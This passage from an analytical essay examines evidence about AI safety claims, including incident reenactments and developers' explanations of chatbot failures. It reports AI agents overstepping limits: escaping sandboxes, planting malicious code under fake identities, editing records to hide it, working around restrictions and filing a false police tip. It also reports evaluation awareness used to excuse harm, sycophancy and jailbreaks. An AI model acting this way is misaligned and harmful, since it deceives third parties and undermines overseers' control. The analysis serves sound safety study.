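| did something severely harmful in the flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| tried to escape its sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| attacked the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Severe harm included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5's 82 percent is good evidence that the real incident was not a fluke, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in actual use, because another AI model ran each scenario and tried to provoke bad behavior.

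The reenactments are also open to the objection that the test was contrived. Whenever a model did severe harm, it had stated that the setting was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The models were right that the setting was fake, since all of it was simulated.

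In these experiments, f(real) was zero and f(test) was high. For blackmail by Claude Opus 4, f(real) was higher than f(test), possibly because a blackmail scenario looks like a test of ethics, which a model passes by behaving well, while a hacking exercise looks like a test of skill, which it passes by breaking in. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model behave either better or worse in a test than in real use, and investigators need to find out which.

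An f(real) of zero is not a good defense, because models sometimes mistake real situations for tests. Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it wrote that PyPI was part of a simulation. The share w is therefore above zero in real situations too, and a model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is real will sometimes do so when the situation is real. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume they are in one when unsure.

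### The British test with deliberate internet access

An incident at AISI made it possible to check the July explanation. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent.

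In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

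AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet so they could download tools, so an accidental connection can't explain what Mythos 5 did in this test. If similar behavior occurs without the suspected cause, that cause isn't necessary for it, though it may still have contributed to the earlier incidents. This is close to what Mayo recommends, which is to test assumptions separately.

The British case is also separate evidence, which a fifth incident at Irregular would not have been. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises that Irregular had built, with the same false statement about internet access, so one false assumption might explain them all without the safety claim being false. The British incident needs its own explanation. With the figures used for the bank's leaks, the four incidents together would lower the probability of the claim from 0.9 to 0.78, and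 the British one would lower it further to 0.59.

AISI's test had other faults that could excuse the failure. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible to solve without exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the models to avoid contacting real people, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. But AISI says the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior, because it also occurred in runs where the model had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The missing filters limit what the incident shows about the product customers use, but they don't explain why the underlying model deceived a stranger.

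AISI's description of the incident is also relevant to *Lessons from a Chimp*, which was written largely by AISI researchers. AISI says that nobody instructed the agent to deceive, and that such goal-directed deception had been "largely theoretical" until recently. The agent had a concrete task and targeted real people, so it wasn't reacting to a fictional dilemma. The incident still doesn't reveal a hidden motive, since AISI thinks the model was trying to complete its task.

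### What is still in dispute

AISI's August report left open whether the agent had understood that it was acting on real people. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

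They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule is sensible when the model's reasons for suspecting a simulation are as poor as these, because otherwise a model could excuse any behavior by writing that the situation isn't real. It would be too harsh if the test were so crude that any competent person would see through it. Anthropic's method of showing the evidence to a fresh copy of the model is one way to tell the two cases apart.

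Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The two explanations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), are improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic has some direct evidence for the training explanation. It gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. That model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. But the researchers measured this in simulations too, so the better score could partly reflect a different reaction to being tested.

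Some commentators still put most of the blame on the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the four incidents to a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the summer's incidents at several organizations. Better monitoring might well have prevented the harm. But a fault in the containment doesn't rule out a fault in the model. AISI (2026) investigated its security and the model's alignment as separate contributors to its own incident.

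Most of the evidence about Anthropic's four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people interpret it, although its revised diagnosis was less favorable to its models than the first. Anthropic published the main Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to more transcripts and to Anthropic staff. On October 20, METR published a more limited assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report using only that report, so they could not independently check what had happened in the four incidents. The terms of the review also let Anthropic veto publication.

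## What is the claim about: the weights, the prompt, the surrounding software or the product version?

In its last reply to the log about "Test Customer 1", the bank supplier denied A5, because the tester had run the assistant's weights without the rest of the installed service. To judge this reply, we need to know what a service consists of and which parts the claim was about.

### A system as a combination

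We can describe a deployed system M by its weights w, system prompt p, scaffold s, safeguards g and version v:

M = (w, p, s, g, v)

Safeguards here are separate programs that block or redirect dangerous requests and answers, such as the supplier's mail filter. The version is the release of the service running at the time, including the software that runs the model on the company's servers.

The claim "our model never discloses account details" mentions only the weights. Read literally, it covers every combination that contains them:

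for every p, s, g and v, (w, p, s, g, v) never does H

A single leak from the tester's stripped-down copy refutes this claim. It does not refute the claim that the bank's installed service never discloses account details, because that claim is about a specific combination of weights, prompt and software that the tester didn't run. The leak may still be evidence against that claim, and its strength depends on how much the missing parts would have changed the result. A critic who says "the bank's assistant leaks" because the bare model did goes too far, as does a supplier who calls the model safe because the full service passed its tests.

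Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* about the "test article", the engineering term for the thing being tested. Evidence from a test article supports a claim about the system in use only as far as the two match. They also note that an agent with a memory may not be the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. If the bank's assistant keeps notes on past emails, the version that answered the daughter in June is not quite the same as the one the supplier tested in March.

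### Changing one part at a time

When the same weights leak in one setup but not in another, engineers can look for the cause by changing one part at a time. If the tester's copy stops leaking when they add the system prompt, but not when they change only the scaffold, the missing prompt probably caused the leak.

This method can fail when parts interact. Suppose the supplier releases a new prompt, which tells the assistant to put figures in a table, and a new, faster mail filter, which doesn't read tables. Customers start to receive other people's balances. Engineers test all four combinations of the old and new prompts and filters, with 100 emails each.

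| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0 leaks | 0 leaks |
| New prompt | 0 leaks | 40 leaks |

An engineer who starts from the old release and changes one part at a time will find nothing wrong with either new part. Another who starts from the new release and restores one part at a time will find that either change stops the leaks, and may blame whichever part they restored first. Both have done the tests correctly, but the fault is in the combination. If f is the leak rate with a given prompt and filter, the size of the interaction is

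f(new, new) − f(new, old) − f(old, new) + f(old, old) = 40 percentage points

The result would be zero if each new part added the same amount to the leak rate whichever version of the other part was in use. Two options for each of five parts give 32 combinations to test, whereas changing one part at a time takes only six tests. Real systems have many more options. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, list interaction between parts among the ways AI agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing, since agents' failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users work together.

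### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

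The bank's engineers could test their four combinations in an afternoon. To do the same for the three changes it named in GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to train eight models, one for each combination. This may be why its diagnosis is so tentative.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial was especially poor at catching it, and so was not a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a model that flatters people will probably do well when they are asked whether they like it.

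The repair involved two parts of the system. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Someone trying to reproduce a sycophantic answer would therefore have used the new weights with a new prompt on Monday morning and the old weights by Wednesday, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had already released five major updates under that name in less than a year, so the claim "GPT-4o is not sycophantic" has no definite meaning without a date.

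### Claude's infrastructure bugs

A system can also go wrong without any change to its weights or prompt. In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Customers of the three services therefore had very different chances of getting a degraded answer from a model with the same name. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected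 much more than average. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third bug appeared when engineers removed a workaround that had been hiding it. They had added the workaround in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token when the temperature was zero. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed to be the underlying cause and removed the workaround, but there was a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Its symptoms came and went depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

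Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The report is about poor answers rather than dangerous ones, but a fault like the third, in which the software drops the most probable next token, could affect safety too. If that token is the start of a refusal, the model may go on to answer the question. The service would then be less safe even though the weights had not changed.

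### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse must mainly be outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail.

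If they are right, a claim such as "this model never helps with phishing" is about the wrong thing, because whether an output helps with phishing depends on the user's plans. The same email can be harmless marketing or part of a fraud, so testing the model more thoroughly would not fix the problem.

Their argument is narrower than the essay's title, since it is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. They also exempt outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help people decide which. This seems right, because the model in the phishing case lacks the information it would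 need to refuse, whereas Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of information when it uploaded a malicious package to a public library, and it chose that action itself.

The case for judging the model directly is strongest when its weights are public. The developer controls only w, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose p, s and g. A claim about the release therefore has to cover every combination that users could realistically build. This is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest instead that if the important defenses are outside the model anyway, open and closed releases may differ little in safety, although a company with a closed model can watch for misuse. In 2024 they judged the added risk from open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities, but models were much worse at that then.

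The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The rules for systems depend mainly on their purpose, so software that assesses people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk whichever model it uses. If one company trained the bank's model and another built the email assistant, they would have different duties under the Act, and a leak by the assistant would not by itself show which company had failed in its duties.

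### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered the same weights under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the latest pair, calls them "the same underlying model".

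Whether a failure of one counts against the other depends on whether the safeguards would have changed the outcome. The table gives three hypothetical failures.

| Failure | What it implies about Fable | What it implies about Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos writes a program for attacking a hospital's computers | Little, if Fable's safeguards would block the request | It sometimes does this |
| Mythos says it has finished a task when it hasn't | It probably does this too, since its extra safeguards have another purpose | It sometimes does this |
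| Fable writes the attack program | It sometimes does this | It probably would too, if the shared model wrote the program |

The condition in the last row matters because Fable's answers don't always come from the shared weights. When the safeguards on Fable 5 flagged a query, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The software blogger paddo writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, was against the fallback model. Such an attack is evidence against a safety claim about the product, because the customer asked Fable and got a harmful answer, but it is almost no evidence about the weights that Fable shares with Mythos.

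System prompts can also make it unclear what a safety claim is about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, and was still working on a solution in training. A company that builds a chatbot on the model with its own prompt can't assume it has the same protection.

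### "That version has been fixed"

Developers often answer a reported failure by saying that they have fixed it. In doing so, they accept that the old version failed, so a claim that it never did is false. They are defending only a new claim about a new combination of weights, prompt and software. If a developer claims that each release never fails, and repairs each one after it does, all of those claims were false.

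It also matters which part the developer fixed. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a jailbreak. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases. Some users thought the restored model had become less intelligent, but paddo writes that an outside testing firm found the weights unchanged, and that the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. So Anthropic had fixed the product without changing the model. The 99 percent figure also covers only one known technique, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a defense can be far more successful than known attacks.

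To check a fix, an outsider can ask what the developer changed and why that would have prevented the failure, then run the original input again. One clean rerun isn't enough if the failure was rare. The outsider also needs to test variations of the input, because a supplier could make the bank's leak disappear by blocking the name "Test Customer 1".

### Evidence from earlier versions

A developer rarely tests a new version from scratch. It relies partly on the previous version's record, which is reasonable if the two are similar. But it then has to rely on the whole record. Let r be the probability that the new version has inherited the old one's behavior in the relevant respect, and q the probability that the new version is safe if it has not. Then

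P(new is safe) = r × P(old was safe) + (1 − r) × q

Suppose that r is 0.8 and q is 0.7. If the old assistant's test results make the supplier 95 percent sure it never leaked, the new one has a 90 percent chance of being safe (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7). If the old assistant definitely leaked, the chance is only 14 percent. The supplier has to use the same r for the passed tests and the leak. Setting r to zero because this is a new version would raise the 14 percent to 70, but the old version's good results would then no longer raise the probability above 70 percent.

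A supplier can give an old version's failures less weight than its successes if it shows what changed. Suppose it shows that the leaks happened because the filter couldn't read tables, replaces the filter, and finds no leaks when it repeats the failed tests and tries new ones. It then has good reason to think that the new version lacks this fault but keeps most of the old version's good behavior. It still needs to check that the repair didn't break anything else. Anthropic's engineers exposed one bug by fixing another, and the changes that OpenAI combined in GPT-4o had all looked like improvements. By the same rule, critics who count an old failure against a new version should also count the tests that the old version passed.

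Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with this kind of question. The AI Act covers some cases by requiring a new compliance assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified.

Anthropic has counted earlier models' failures against a later model at least once. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the summer's break-ins, which had involved earlier models such as Mythos 5. Anthropic raised the estimate even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 when it reenacted those incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes the following version's system card as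 updating this assessment rather than starting again, and he tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

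## How developers have explained chatbot failures, from Tay to Grok

Developers usually have to explain a public failure within days, before anyone could finish investigating it. In most of their explanations, they deny one of the five assumptions, and which one they deny affects what they fix. A company that blames its users denies A2, the assumption that the input was in scope, and may respond by restricting what users can do. A company that blames a faulty prompt denies A5, the assumption that the right thing was under test, and may edit a few lines of the prompt without changing the model.

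### Tay and the "coordinated attack"

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Within hours, Tay was posting racist messages. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

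Public evidence supported this. Users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, as Neowin describes, and some of the worst tweets came from that command. A slur repeated on command is weak evidence of what a chatbot would write unprompted. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive messages of its own, which the repeat command doesn't explain.

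Blaming attackers was also a weak way to deny A2, because Microsoft had invited all of Twitter to talk to Tay and had built the command that the attackers abused. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, partly conceded this in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He apologized and admitted that the company had prepared for abuse but overlooked this kind of attack.

Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about drugs, then got stuck repeating one sentence, and Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft never relaunched Tay with the weakness repaired, so nobody could check whether the repair would have been enough.

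### Bing Chat and long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, for a limited group of users. Some of them received hostile or emotional replies. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It said this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it. Microsoft thus treated long conversations as unusual use but also admitted that the model handled them badly.

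Soon afterward, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. This made the explanation easy to test. If long sessions caused the strange replies, the limit should have stopped them. Anyone with access could check by looking for a strange reply within five turns.

Microsoft had weaker evidence that long sessions were rare. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But problems started at 15 questions, or about 30 messages if replies count, so the figure doesn't show how many conversations were long enough to go wrong.

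Microsoft also changed other things, so it is hard to tell how much the turn limit helped. It raised the limit to six and let users choose the chatbot's tone, according to a later Microsoft update. cloud4scieng's *A Fascinating Chat with New Bing* (2023) reports that most of Bing's answers in late March were similar to those it had given in mid-February. But when the discussion turned to how it used logic, Bing began to answer, cut itself off and asked to change the subject, so something other than the turn limit was apparently now stopping some replies.

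### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, attributed the instruction to a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

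The evidence for this cause was unusually good because outsiders had found the line before xAI explained anything. We would also expect the line to produce the bias that people had noticed. It was less clear how the line had got into Grok's prompt. According to VentureBeat, Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could change the prompt without review. Babuschkin had written that he wished the employee had asked for confirmation, which suggests that nothing had forced them to ask.

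On May 14, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change bypassed xAI's usual code review. xAI promised checks to stop this from happening again and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

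A new instruction in the prompt would explain why Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. But xAI was the main source for when and how the prompt had changed, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the person responsible.

Grok also cast doubt that month on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not yet said whether this had the same cause, and the company later blamed the same modification. That explanation is harder to accept, because an instruction about South Africa gives no reason to expect doubts about the Holocaust. Either the modification was broader than xAI had described, or this failure had another cause.

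### July 2025: "independent of the underlying language model"

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the next four days, xAI and Musk gave several explanations.

Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. PC Gamer reports that he then blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it. Both remarks put some of the blame on users, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok had sometimes made Nazi references unprompted.

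Late on July 11, xAI published a much more detailed account. An update on the night of July 7 had added outdated instructions to Grok's replies on X, and it stayed active for 16 hours. The company said the cause was in code upstream of the chatbot and was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). This explanation contradicts A5, because it implies that the posts are no evidence against the model itself.

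To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see what changes. It identified three instructions, reproduced in Willison (2025). One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread instead of refusing to join in.

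This is the right kind of test, and some outside evidence supports its result. Mowshowitz (2025) noted reports in *No, Grok, No* that the private version of Grok, which people used outside public threads, had behaved normally. If both versions ran on the same model, the prompt or the surrounding software must have caused the difference in behavior.

Writing before xAI's detailed statement, Mowshowitz doubted that the prompt was the whole cause. Users had already found a suspicious line in it, but he was very confident that adding that line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. He had not tested this and was judging from experience. He suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model.

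Both accounts could be right if the failure required both Grok's weights and the new instructions, just as the bank's leak required both the new prompt and the new mail filter. Grok's weights may have been harmless under the old instructions, and the new instructions might have been harmless with other weights. The update would then be independent of the model, as xAI said, but the failure would still depend on the model. xAI published the three instructions, so anyone can try them on another company's model, but only xAI could put them back into the July version of Grok's reply software.

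Musk soon undercut the claim that the model was not involved. In a July 12 post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing bias and "mechahitler". He said he had spent hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected a later model to do much better, which implies that the problem depended at least partly on the model.

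xAI deleted some of the July posts, took Grok's replies offline for a time, removed the outdated code and published the new prompt. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting its president. Within days, a newly released version, Grok 4, was also calling itself MechaHitler, but for a different reason. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier failure. Willison reports that xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of its earlier versions.

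### January 2026: images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly, and some showed children. In mid-January, Musk wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask for them, that it refuses to make anything illegal, and that hostile prompts sometimes have unexpected results.

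Musk was again blaming users, and this time the excuse was weaker than it had been for Tay. Many of the requests were plain instructions to change someone's clothes, with no trick in them, and xAI had chosen to offer photo editing. Only a request can test a claim that Grok refuses to sexualize people without their consent, so the fact that Grok never made such an image unasked doesn't support that claim.

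The company first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. This didn't remove the cause, since subscribers could still make the same requests. X then announced that it had blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing. This restriction addresses the cause, and outsiders can test it. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

### Anthropic's "unintended" actions

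Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

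In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember someone nearby who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

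Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. This explanation partly contradicts A3, the assumption that the output was misbehavior. The explanation is plausible because Claude had nothing to gain from the tip, but it doesn't protect a claim that Claude never sends false information to the police from refutation.

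Anthropic also said that its instructions had banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. This defends Claude only if a false murder tip is not destructive. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police pointed to the "real victims, grieving families and investigators" in unsolved cases, so they would presumably consider the tip destructive.

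For most of the other cases, Anthropic blamed the model. When Claude couldn't finish a task, it tended to work around restrictions instead of stopping, which Anthropic called "persistence". Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but added that real users give unclear instructions every day (PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, 2026). Having conceded this, Anthropic can't dismiss the failures as products of badly written tests.

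The police could confirm the incident without relying on Anthropic because they found the tip in their own records. It was dated July 18 and had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The records can't show why Claude sent it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police in early October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

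Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case it described in its own tests, a modest result because it covers only known cases. The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The cutoff prevents a repeat during testing, but it doesn't show whether the model would now stop at a restriction by itself.

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. In response, the White House's AI task force demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by their agents.

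### Do the explanations pass?

The table applies the two tests for an excuse to each case: whether outsiders could check the stated cause, and whether removing it ended the failure.

| Failure | Cause given | Assumption denied | What outsiders could check | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Coordinated attack | A2 | The repeat command, in public tweets | Microsoft withdrew Tay, so there was no test |
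| Bing Chat, 2023 | Long conversations | A2, in part | Behavior within the turn limit | Other changes obscured the limit's effect |
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee's prompt change | A5 | The line itself | xAI removed the line |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorized prompt change | A5 | The pattern of replies, but not the change | Another prompt failure in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions in other code | A5 | The three instructions, on other models | The name "MechaHitler" returned by another route |
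| Grok, January 2026 | Users' requests | A2 | Many of the requests, which were public | The first restriction left the cause in place |
| Claude, 2026 | Persistence, and unclear instructions | A3 and A4, in part | The false tip, in police records | The new tools blocked the known cases |

Considered individually, the explanations that blame Grok's failures on its prompt are fairly credible. Strong independent evidence supports the February explanation. The May and July explanations are specific and fit how suddenly the behavior appeared. None of them is ad hoc in the way that "the assistant must have known it was a drill" would be.

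xAI's explanations hold up less well as a series than individually. The Decoder reported that xAI called the July failure an isolated incident, although it was the third in five months that the company had blamed on Grok's instructions. The May explanation had led to a rule against unauthorized changes, but the July update does not seem to have been unauthorized, so the rule would not have stopped it. Each repair addressed how the last bad instruction had got in, but a small edit could still change Grok's behavior drastically. By Lakatos's standard, the series would have been progressive if xAI had used it to predict which edits were dangerous and tested those edits before release.

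Publishing the prompts was an improvement, because outsiders could compare a change in Grok's behavior with a dated change in its instructions. But this works only if the published text is everything the model receives. In early July, before the worst posts, an X user quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that Grok's political answers had changed while the published prompts had not. The outdated instructions of July 7 were also added by other code, so someone reading the published prompt might not have seen them. Changes to the model's weights don't appear in the published prompts either.

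### Clearing the model and blaming the company

An explanation that attributes a failure to something other than the model often counts against the company's controls. If poor checking of changes to Grok's instructions caused all three prompt failures, together they are no stronger evidence against a safety claim about Grok's weights than one failure would be. But each of them contradicts a claim that xAI keeps harmful instructions out of its product, and the evidence comes from xAI itself. People who read Grok's replies on X were using the whole product, so it didn't matter to them which part had failed.

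Some explanations reflect worse on the company than others. xAI's May explanation was better for the company than its February one, because an employee getting around a sound review process is less damning than a process that never required review. Tay's attackers were real, but the explanation still reflects badly on Microsoft's preparation, as Lee acknowledged. In its October report, Anthropic blamed Claude's persistence but also conceded that its own monitoring and instructions had been inadequate.

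### Honest diagnosis or damage control

Critics have long suspected that such statements are mainly public relations. In 2016, Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph predicted that Microsoft would present Tay as a well-meaning experiment gone wrong and start a debate about hateful Twitter users. After Babuschkin blamed an employee in February 2025, one X user replied that he was "literally doing damage control". Companies have good reasons to describe a fault as isolated, external to the model and already fixed, because such a fault is less embarrassing than a lasting one and probably easier to defend in court.

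The more charitable view is that engineers report the first cause they find because users want a quick answer and the service has to be repaired. Prompt changes are among the easiest causes to find, since a company can reverse one within hours and see what happens, while retraining a model takes far longer. Early explanations would then tend to blame prompts even if everyone was honest, and they would often need correcting, as when Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the summer's break-ins.

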